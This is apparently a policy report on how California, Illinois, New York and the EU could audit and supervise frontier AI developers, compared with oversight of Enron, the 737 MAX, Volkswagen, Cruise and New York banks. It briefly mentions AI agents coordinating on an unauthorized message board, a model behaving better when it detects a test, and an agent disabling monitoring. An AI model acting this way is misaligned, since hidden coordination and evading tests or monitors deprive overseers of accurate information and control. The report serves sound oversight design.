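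A detailed standard can also become outdated. Singer and colleagues warn that because AI is changing quickly, governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies. If a law specified the 20 specialists and 40 hours, it might take a year to change those numbers after someone found a better test. The legislature could instead put the goal and the required level of protection in the law, and let an agency update the test methods by regulation. The law could also set more than one level of protection. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a draft of SB 813 defined an "advanced safety standard", so legislators have already considered asking for more than a minimum.

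The report also proposes limits on recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could cap the practice. A certificate for the original model would be of little use because the successor could have different abilities. If models began to produce successors faster than evaluators could test them, certificates would go out of date even under a well-written standard.

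None of this is binding yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. His statement, as quoted by CalMatters, does not mention testing standards. Without such standards, the state could license verification organizations but leave each one to decide what counts as a safe model.

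## Who would audit the developers, and who checks the auditors?

Even with clear standards to audit against, auditors would be private organizations, usually chosen and paid by the developers they audit. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit from 2028. California has passed two laws on who may audit AI systems, but neither requires a company to hire an auditor. Since the Enron scandal, US regulators of financial auditors have routinely repeated part of an auditor's work as a check, but neither state requires its officials to do this for AI audits.

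### The Illinois audit

The duty applies to large frontier developers from January 1, 2028, and the Illinois General Assembly's text of the act gives a company that joins this group later 90 days to hire an auditor. If a developer's revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2028, for instance, it counts as large from January 1, 2029, and needs an auditor by April 1. The audit then has five steps:

1. The developer chooses the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must be competent, which includes having experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models.
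2. The developer gives the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and it may restrict note-taking and copying.
3. The auditor writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties. The report explains any material deviations, assesses the company's internal controls, describes the auditor's methods and discloses conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.
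4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General.
5. The developer keeps the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

Officials receive the same kind of redacted report as the public. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. Even when officials ask for the report, the act gives them access "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps by subpoena.

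The developer decides which parts of the audit report to black out, as it does with its published framework. If an auditor found that staff had skipped a hacking test before a release, the company could argue that naming the test would endanger its cybersecurity. The Attorney General might then learn that a deviation occurred but not what it was.

The audit is also limited to the section of the act on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and truthful statements. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor could confirm that a developer had followed its own procedure for handling incidents without checking whether it had told the state within 72 hours. Yet developers may follow a federal law in place of the Illinois act only if that law requires audits of incident reporting as well.

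The act doesn't set a deadline for finishing the audit, so a developer could hire an auditor in January 2028 and receive the report much later. If the developer hires no auditor, the Attorney General can seek the act's main civil penalties. The act has no penalty for an auditor that does careless or dishonest work.

### Following a framework and judging it

The Illinois audit leads only to a process certificate, and the act doesn't require anyone outside the company to judge whether its framework is strict enough.

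A framework might commit a developer to testing each model's knowledge of biology before release and adding safeguards if the model scores above 80%. If an auditor confirms that the developer ran the test in time and the model scored 78%, the developer complied. But a biologist might say that the test was too easy, or that a model scoring 60% could already help someone make a pathogen. The auditor's required recommendations concern the company's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance", so the report need not mention these objections.

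Compliance audits are still worth having because they can catch broken promises, and they require fewer rare skills than judging whether a framework is good enough. SB 53 doesn't require even these audits, because legislators removed its audit requirement before passing it. Three other recent California AI bills also lost their audit requirements, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing.

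Like the Stanford critics of SB 53, at least one regulated company now wants more than disclosure. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that it was time to "go beyond transparency" to binding regulation. He wanted qualified third parties to test models above a compute threshold, and the government to block or reverse the release of any that failed.

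Anthropic's accompanying proposal would have evaluators judge the substance of a developer's safety claims. They would have access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted risk report, and would publish a review of whether the analysis was rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate, and whether they disagreed with the company's estimate of the risk. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would also require a review of substance. Developers would have to retain a federally licensed auditor twice a year to assess whether their framework was adequate and whether they had complied with it. The licensing office would receive the results and could refer violations to the US Attorney General.

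A failed compliance audit is much better evidence in court than an evaluator's opinion that the framework is weak, because without a clear standard, two competent evaluators could disagree about whether the 80% threshold should be 60%. Such an opinion would be more useful to officials who write standards.

### California's two laws on auditors

Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are auditors that can judge risk. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish application requirements, designation criteria, and procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, according to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

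The scheme is voluntary. The law doesn't require any company to engage an IVO or undergo an audit before releasing a model. It also says the state is not endorsing any AI system. An IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and changes in its funding, but doesn't have to send them its findings about a particular model.

SB 813 gives developers one possible reason to hire an IVO anyway. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The clause refers to whether the audit was performed, not to what it found. A developer could cite the audit as evidence of care, and the plaintiff could respond by quoting the problems the auditor found.

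The version of the bill before the Assembly committee in July would have created a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, with seats for AI businesses, an academic, civil society, workers, the state accountancy board and the Attorney General. The commission would have written minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for companies that wanted to go beyond it. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, welcomed amendments of August 24 that removed the commission and its standards.

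That change left the agency without a state standard for what a safe model is. Under the final law, applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether those are good enough. It must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the technology best, but they would also help choose the people who might later examine their employers.

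AB 1405 sets up a registry for a broader group of auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must register first, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not review their own work or take on a client if a business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject for the client during the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they take part in the audit.

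The agency can investigate reports of misconduct, remove an auditor from the registry, and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules are exempt from most of the independence standards, and the state accountancy board handles complaints about them. The auditor gives its report to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to send it to the state. Officials may therefore have trouble noticing a bad audit unless an employee or competitor complains.

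Developers will probably want one audit that serves both states, since the framework duties are nearly identical, but the rules on audit records can conflict. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years, while the Illinois act lets developers stop an auditor from copying or retaining materials. An auditor covered by both laws would have to negotiate an arrangement, perhaps a sealed archive at the developer's office.

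### When the client pays

Under SB 813's criteria, an IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates" but may not accept a fee that depends on the result. Illinois has a similar rule. This prevents an auditor from earning more for a favorable report, but the auditor could still worry about losing future work. If an audit costs $2 million and a developer might renew the contract five times, a harsh report puts $10 million of future income at risk.

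Financial auditing had this problem long before AI auditing did. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was an important client for its Houston office. Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Big accounting firms then checked one another through peer review, and a month after the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed a review by Deloitte.

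Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors now hires them, and auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year, and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. Its inspectors select individual audits and read the working papers. Fees from public companies and brokers fund the board, so the audit firms don't choose or pay their inspectors.

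PCAOB inspections seem to improve audits. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some countries had refused to let the board's inspectors in, so the board could inspect only some of these auditors. Those it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in a client's controls. The countries also differed in other ways, but this comparison is better evidence than a before-and-after count.

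Many audits remain poor. The board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors select difficult audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The board has also had trouble with its own staff. KPMG hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, then revised working papers in advance. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

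Changing who pays the auditor can help more directly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule.

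A developer's safety culture is harder to re-measure than a smokestack's emissions, but Illinois could still copy much of the Gujarat design because it already charges large developers for the cost of administering its act. The legislature could let the emergency agency assign auditors and pay them from a similar charge. Anthropic also proposes government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer.

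### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Amodei models AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. The FAA has long delegated part of this work to manufacturers' employees because it could not hire enough engineers to check every component. At Boeing, these employees reviewed designs on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but some FAA specialists did not learn of the change. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to oversee its certification.

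A 2020 investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a delay he considered potentially catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. The committee also obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing employees in this role, and 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure".

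Congress then required the FAA to approve each representative and made it illegal for managers to put undue pressure on them. These changes helped, but in 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs.

Boeing's representatives were less independent than an outside auditor would be, so the comparison is not exact. The FAA's failure is more instructive, because the agency had its own engineers and broad powers to see Boeing's documents. It missed a dangerous change because it relied on others to point it out. Illinois officials will have a redacted report, and the act does not require them to hire technical staff.

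| System | Who chooses and pays the reviewer | What the authority receives | Who checks the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Developer | Redacted report | No body has this duty |
| California IVOs and registered auditors | The company, if it wants an audit | Information on the auditor and its methods | Government Operations Agency, with the accountancy board for accountants |
| Accounts of US public companies | The company, through independent directors | Working papers for the audits it inspects | PCAOB, through regular inspections |
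| Boeing 737 MAX certification | Boeing employed the representatives | Design documents, but not every important change | FAA |

### Are there enough auditors?

Several organizations examined frontier models in 2026. Much of their work dealt with an incident or a model's abilities, whereas an Illinois auditor will have to examine a company's compliance over a whole year. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published reports in August on the Hugging Face attack. METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, which suggests that METR had extensive access to internal records. It needed OpenAI's cooperation for this, as the UK's AI Security Institute did for its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

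Developers have promised more access. In his September 12 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. A voluntary White House accord later that month also called for an outside auditor.

An evaluator who works inside a developer's offices can ask the same day why a test was canceled, and may hear about problems that nobody wrote down. But evaluators who spend months with the same colleagues may become reluctant to embarrass them, as Boeing's experience suggests. Their independence depends largely on whether the developer can dismiss them and whether they can speak publicly. Anthropic's June proposal would let evaluators publish concerns about a developer's conduct, as long as they kept confidential information secret. A state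 can't enforce such pledges as a legal duty to host evaluators, although a company that lied publicly about keeping its promise might face a claim of deception.

Compliance audits would not require many people. If ten large developers each needed six auditors for three months a year, the work would take 15 full-time staff. Accounting firms could supply most of them and hire a few specialists. The Illinois competence rule would allow this, since it requires experience employing or contracting with experts but doesn't specify how many.

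Finding people to judge whether a framework is good enough is much harder, because strict independence rules exclude some of the best candidates, as they would have for SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models. An auditing firm with only about ten possible clients might also get a fifth of its revenue from one of them, whereas Enron accounted for less than 1% of the revenue of its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

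### The case against mandatory audits

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups have called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent", according to the Assembly committee. They wrote in a letter on AB 1405 that the field lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources for complex audits. Compulsory audits under those conditions could be expensive and give the public false confidence.

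The Business Software Alliance objected to SB 813 more broadly, arguing that the state should decide which uses of AI need outside verification before it designates verifiers. It wanted auditors to be accredited under international standards, and noted that SB 813 doesn't require a minimum level of experience or independent proof that an applicant's methods work. It also warned that the clause on lawsuits could make a voluntary audit hard to refuse, because a company without one might look negligent. It proposed instead that companies run risk management programs and assess the impact of their own systems.

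The point about qualifications is good, but it is as much a reason for stricter criteria as for abandoning the scheme. The fear about lawsuits is also reasonable. The alliance had asked for a clause stating that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence, and the final law doesn't contain one. The proposed alternative is weaker, because in both cases the company would again be checking itself. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a risk management program.

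The industry is also less united than the letters suggest. The alliance's members include OpenAI, which publicly supported the Illinois bill requiring audits, and EY, an accounting firm that could sell them.

Waiting for the field to mature may not work either. Firms have little reason to train AI auditors while few companies have to hire one, so Illinois' requirement will probably do more to create a profession than California's voluntary designation. Morrison Foerster already advises developers to identify potential auditors before January 2028. California won't be much help to them, since it has until that same month to publish its criteria for IVOs and until January 2029 to open its registry.

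## How do state regulators check cars, self-driving vehicles and banks?

Illinois officials will check AI developers through an auditor the developer chooses and a report the developer can redact. State agencies have stronger ways to check other complex products. The California Air Resources Board tests cars for pollution, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants and suspends permits for self-driving cars, and New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) examines the computer security of banks and insurers. All three agencies have caught companies giving them false or incomplete information.

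### Vehicle emissions and Volkswagen

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in California, the Air Resources Board must certify that it meets the applicable pollution limits. The company runs the required tests and files the results with a description of the car's emission controls. It must also disclose every auxiliary emission control device, meaning any part or software that changes how the controls work in particular conditions. For example, if software weakens the controls for a few minutes to protect a cold engine, the company must tell the board when and why this happens. The board can repeat the tests in its own laboratory and test cars that customers already own.

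In the standard emissions test, a car runs on rollers while a driver follows a published sequence of speeds and instruments collect the exhaust. Using the same sequence for every car makes the results comparable but also makes the test easy to recognize. Volkswagen took advantage of this in diesel cars it sold in the United States from model year 2009. Its software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. On rollers, the wheels turn quickly but nobody steers. The software ran the emission controls in full when the readings matched a test and cut them back in ordinary driving. Volkswagen admitted putting this software in nearly half a million vehicles, according to Yacobucci's *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (2015), a briefing for Congress.

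Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars in 2013 and measuring their emissions on the road. They worked with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, was 0.07 grams per mile. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the board's laboratory tests on rollers. The third car, a BMW, stayed close to the limit on most routes, so faulty instruments were an unlikely explanation.

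The results came out in May 2014 and led the board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to investigate, according to Biodiesel Magazine's *US EPA busts VW on diesel emissions cheat device, VW responds*. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and recalled about 500,000 cars in late 2014 to fix the problem. The recall lowered emissions only somewhat, according to Angry Bear, a blog that discusses the board's letter to the company. The two agencies then made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the results. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on September 3, 2015.

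The EPA and the California Air Resources Board both announced violations by Volkswagen on September 18. The EPA alleged that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. The board gave Volkswagen 45 business days to respond. It later rejected the company's recall plan and issued a formal notice of violation, which allowed for "a broader array of potential remedies", according to the board's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*.

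The board also notified carmakers that it would use enhanced procedures to test modern diesel cars, according to its *Statement by CARB regarding enhanced testing of modern light-duty diesel engines*. In a November letter to Volkswagen, the California Air Resources Board (2015) described a new screening method that it used in addition to the standard test cycles. Its engineers had tried the method on an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg with larger engines. Later that month, Audi, which made those engines, admitted that the engines had three undisclosed auxiliary devices, according to the board's *Air Resources Board orders Volkswagen, Audi & Porsche to draft recall plan*.

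In 2016, Volkswagen agreed to a US settlement worth up to $14.7 billion over the smaller engines. Up to $10 billion was for buying back cars and compensating owners, $2.7 billion for projects to reduce pollution, and $2 billion for charging stations and other support for electric cars. In 2017, the company agreed to pay the federal government a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. It also paid California about $154 million in penalties and costs. The law counted each car separately, so at the federal maximum of $37,500 a car, the potential liability for 482,000 cars was about $18 billion. SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation doesn't rise with the number of people who use a model.

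A state can already copy part of the road test by buying access to a released model and comparing its behavior with the developer's published results. But a closed model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can read the tester's questions, may recognize the account, and can replace the model overnight. When the board borrows a car from its owner, Volkswagen does not know which car is being tested, and the car stays the same until the test is over. To test a closed model, the state would need ordinary-looking accounts, permission to ask dangerous questions without having those accounts closed, and a reliable record of which version answered. If the developer has published the weights, the state can avoid most of these problems by downloading a copy.

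A mismatch between test and ordinary behavior would also prove less than it did with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote the software that recognized the test. An AI model may learn during training to behave better when it detects a test, without anyone at the company intending it. The mismatch would show that the test results were unreliable, but the state would need internal records to show that the developer had lied.

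The board's power over new cars depends on federal permission. The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, but the EPA can grant California a waiver. In June 2025, President Donald Trump signed congressional resolutions that revoked three waivers, including the one for California's plan to end most sales of new gasoline cars by 2035. California and other states sued the same day, and the case was still undecided at the start of 2026. The resolutions left older waivers in place, so the board could still certify cars, but under less demanding rules. SB 53 doesn't need a waiver, but Congress could override it.

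### Self-driving cars and Cruise

A company that wants to run a self-driving car in California needs a permit from the DMV. If it carries paying passengers, it also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. In October 2023, Cruise, which General Motors controlled, had permission from both to run driverless taxis in San Francisco.

On the night of October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle braked, ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

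Cruise employees met state and federal officials the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video they showed the department ended when the vehicle first stopped, and they did not mention that the vehicle had moved again. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, did not see the dragging in its meeting either. Cruise tried to show the full video, but technical difficulties kept that part from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

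The omission in the written report is harder to explain as an accident. NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after a crash, and Cruise left out the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video the same day, but did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash. NHTSA's staff found the omission by comparing the reports with the video.

The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. *What to Know*, an account by the law firm J&Y Law, identifies that agency as NHTSA. The DMV then asked Cruise for the missing footage and received it on October 13. On October 24, it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service, effective immediately. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

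The DMV gave two reasons in its suspension order. The vehicle's movement after the crash suggested that Cruise's cars might not respond safely to similar accidents, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV did not have to prove in court that anyone had meant to deceive it. Cruise had five days to request a hearing, which the DMV then had to hold within 21 days, but the suspension would continue in the meantime. The suspension had no fixed end date, and the DMV would lift it only once satisfied that Cruise had corrected the problems, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

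| Authority | Basis for action | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information | Suspension of driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Withholding the full facts for 15 days | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million and at least two years of closer oversight |
| US Attorney | False record intended to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

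The California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, and the commission issued a ruling asking it to justify paying less than the full $112,500. Under the NHTSA settlement, Cruise had to report on its fleet, its software updates and its traffic violations, and meet the agency every quarter. The deferred prosecution agreement allowed prosecutors to revive the criminal charge if Cruise broke its terms.

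The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. The suspension mattered far more because it stopped Cruise's driverless operations in the state where its main market was. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

### The DMV's 2026 rules

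In April 2026, the California DMV adopted stricter rules for self-driving vehicles. A company must test its vehicles first with a safety driver and then without one. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum distance for each phase as 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 miles for heavy trucks.

These distances are long enough to reveal common failures but much too short to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. In the United States, about one person dies for every 80 million miles of driving. A company whose cars drove 100,000 miles without a death could say with 95% confidence only that their rate was below about three deaths per 100,000 miles, which is 2,400 times the human rate. To show with the same confidence that their rate was no higher than the human rate, the cars would have to drive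 about 240 million miles without a death.

The DMV therefore also requires a safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operations. California DMV's regulation, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, includes "artificial intelligence safety" among the safety case's subjects. The department can bring in outside experts to review the safety case. The manufacturer must also certify that it is satisfied, based on its tests, that its vehicles are safe for public roads. California thus already requires some companies to sign a statement that an AI product is safe. That statement covers a specific vehicle in specified places and conditions, so it is a much narrower claim than one about a general-purpose model.

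The federal approach is closer to SB 53. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has encouraged manufacturers to publish voluntary safety assessments, but it doesn't approve them. According to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), manufacturers have tended to submit general descriptions of their products. AI developers' safety frameworks could easily be just as general.

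Several of the new rules address what went wrong with Cruise. Companies must send the DMV the full crash report they file with NHTSA, and the DMV can demand related video and technical data. It can suspend a company's permit for submitting misleading information in any filing, or for failing to answer an information request on time and in the specified form. Vehicles must also record sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. The recording rule would not have preserved the most important footage in the Cruise case, because the dragging happened after the collision.

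The DMV can now restrict a permit without suspending it. It can reduce the number of cars or the hours they operate, bar them from certain roads or weather conditions, or require a person in the vehicle. Local emergency officials can also order cars out of an area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes.

The rules have weaknesses that an AI regulator's rules would share. Covington points out that the DMV must decide whether a vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define. Companies objected that the safety case covers more than industry standards require, and worried about showing confidential material to outside reviewers. Some of the vehicle design requirements may conflict with federal authority. The $3,275 application fee would pay for little of an expert's time, so a state that reviewed safety cases for frontier models would need to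 charge much more.

For AI, the most useful part of this system is that a company has to cooperate to keep its permit. The DMV could suspend a car company's permit for an inadequate answer, so delay would cost the company money. SB 53 doesn't require AI developers to hold a permit, so if one holds back records, California's Attorney General has to go to court to get them.

The DMV's partial restrictions would also work well for AI. An agency could limit a model to vetted customers, reduce how many agents a developer may run at once, disable a dangerous tool, or require a person to approve certain actions. When the evidence is uncertain, these measures would be easier to justify than a complete shutdown. But the agency would have trouble checking that a developer had complied, because a model running on the company's own computers is much harder to observe than a driverless car on a city street.

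### Banks, insurers and the yearly certification

DFS regulates the cybersecurity of banks, insurers and other financial companies under Part 500, a regulation adopted in 2017. Companies must assess their risks, control who can access their systems, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and file a statement on their compliance every April.

On an early version of the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) *Certification of Compliance*, a company's board or senior officers confirmed that they had reviewed the necessary documents and that, to the best of their knowledge, the company complied. Under the original rule, companies sent no supporting documents with the certification. They had to keep the records behind it for five years and show them to DFS examiners on request, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher.

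The original rule let a company certify only full compliance, so one that met nearly every requirement had no suitable form to file. DFS fixed this with amendments in November 2023. A company now either certifies that it materially complied during the previous year or files an acknowledgment of noncompliance that lists the failures and gives a timeline for fixing them. Its highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign (JD Supra, *Are You Ready for It?*), which the earlier rule did not require of either (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The April 2026 filing was the first to cover all the amendments (Cooley, *NYDFS Refresher Series*).

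The second signature makes it harder for a chief executive to blame a technical department, or for the security officer to claim that management never asked. The acknowledgment is just as valuable because it lets a company admit a problem instead of making a false statement or missing the filing. An AI developer could use a similar form to report, for example, that it had released two models before finishing the tests in its safety framework. The state could then look for similar lapses at other companies.

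DFS requires signatures, but its examiners can also ask a company for its risk assessments, penetration test results and lists of who can access its systems, then interview staff about anything that looks wrong. They don't have to suspect a violation first, which is the main difference from an attorney general's investigation.

Two cases show how false certifications come to light:

- **National Securities, April 2021:** The brokerage agreed to pay DFS $3 million after four breaches between 2018 and 2020, two of which it had not reported as required. DFS found that the company had certified compliance for 2019 without having fully introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password.
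- **Robinhood Crypto, August 2022:** The cryptocurrency company agreed to pay $30 million after a routine examination led to a wider investigation. DFS found serious weaknesses in its controls against money laundering and in its cybersecurity program, and concluded that it should not have certified compliance with either set of rules for 2019. Much of the case concerned money laundering, so the penalty was not for the false certification alone.

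The certifications did not prevent either problem, but they gave DFS a violation that was simple to prove. Its lawyers could compare what the company had signed with the controls it had in place on the relevant date. They did not have to show that a missing control had caused a particular breach.

New York's AI office is part of DFS, so it can draw on people who know how to run this system. The office may be able to require a yearly certification by regulation, but without an inspection clause in the RAISE Act, it would have no routine way to check whether the signed certifications are accurate.

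### Which powers could a state use on AI developers?

| Power | Existing example | Does a state have it over AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Test the product without the company's help | The Air Resources Board tests cars that customers own | Only for released models, and the developer controls the version unless the weights are public |
| Withhold approval until the company explains a problem | The board and the EPA refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels | No. New York and Illinois require a current disclosure statement, but it doesn't depend on safety |
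| Suspend or restrict operation immediately | The DMV suspended Cruise's permits | No. California officials proposed emergency shutdown orders in November 2026 |
| Examine records without suspecting a violation | DFS examines financial companies | No. An attorney general can demand records in an investigation |
| Make senior officers certify compliance | DFS requires two signatures a year | Not under the three frontier laws, though New York might add this by regulation |
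| Compare results with a fixed limit | The board measures grams of pollution per mile | No. None of the three laws sets a limit for dangerous abilities |

In each case, the agency relied on evidence beyond the company's filing to discover the deception. University researchers measured emissions from Volkswagen's cars, another agency told the DMV about Cruise, and DFS learned of the false certifications through an investigation and an examination. An AI regulator would need similar ways to check a developer's account against other evidence.

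Agencies could start by sharing reports, which would cost little. If Cruise had dealt only with the DMV, the department might have learned about the dragging much later. California's Office of Emergency Services could routinely send incident reports to the Attorney General, who could compare them with what the company had told federal officials or other states. Investigators could then ask the company about any differences, which would not always mean that it had lied.

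Legal protection for outside researchers would also help. The West Virginia team could drive a car without Volkswagen's permission, but a developer can close the account of someone who tests a model for dangerous abilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends safe harbors, which would protect such evaluators from penalties when they test in good faith. Even then, researchers could not see models that developers use only internally. Unlike a crash on a San Francisco street, an incident inside a company, such as an agent disabling monitoring, may have no outside witnesses.

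The power to withhold approval is stronger but also the hardest to use well. The Air Resources Board could refuse to certify Volkswagen's new diesels because it had a clear limit and measurements the company could not explain. A state reviewing a frontier model would have no such limit, and its tests would be less reliable, so it could block a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

The DMV shows that a permit can work without a precise numerical limit, but its officials have crash reports, traffic violations and years of test driving to consult. For now, a state may do better to start with the security of model weights, because security specialists already know how to check whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, logs access to sensitive files and removes former employees' accounts. An agency could adapt Part 500's requirements to developers, have two executives certify compliance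 each year, and send examiners to inspect the records. This would make models harder to steal, though it would not show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

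## How does the European Commission supervise the same models?

The European Commission, the executive branch of the European Union, has powers over AI developers that the three states lack. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand access to a model, require the developer to withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines without first going to court. The Commission's AI Office has been able to use these powers since August 2, 2026. By early December, the office had sent developers formal questions but had not announced any model evaluation or fine.

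### Which models the act covers

The act's strictest rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three state laws. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would fall below SB 53's threshold but well above the European one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, cites Epoch AI's estimates that, as of May 2026, three models were above 10^26 operations and about fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, since many developers publish too little for a reliable estimate.

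According to *Article 52* in the European Commission's online edition of the act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the the threshold has been or will be passed, so the Commission should receive evidence about compute that California never does. The developer can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

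If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative. It can also designate smaller models, and says its criteria include capabilities, number of users and access to tools. In the three states, extending the law to a small but dangerous model would probably require a new statute.

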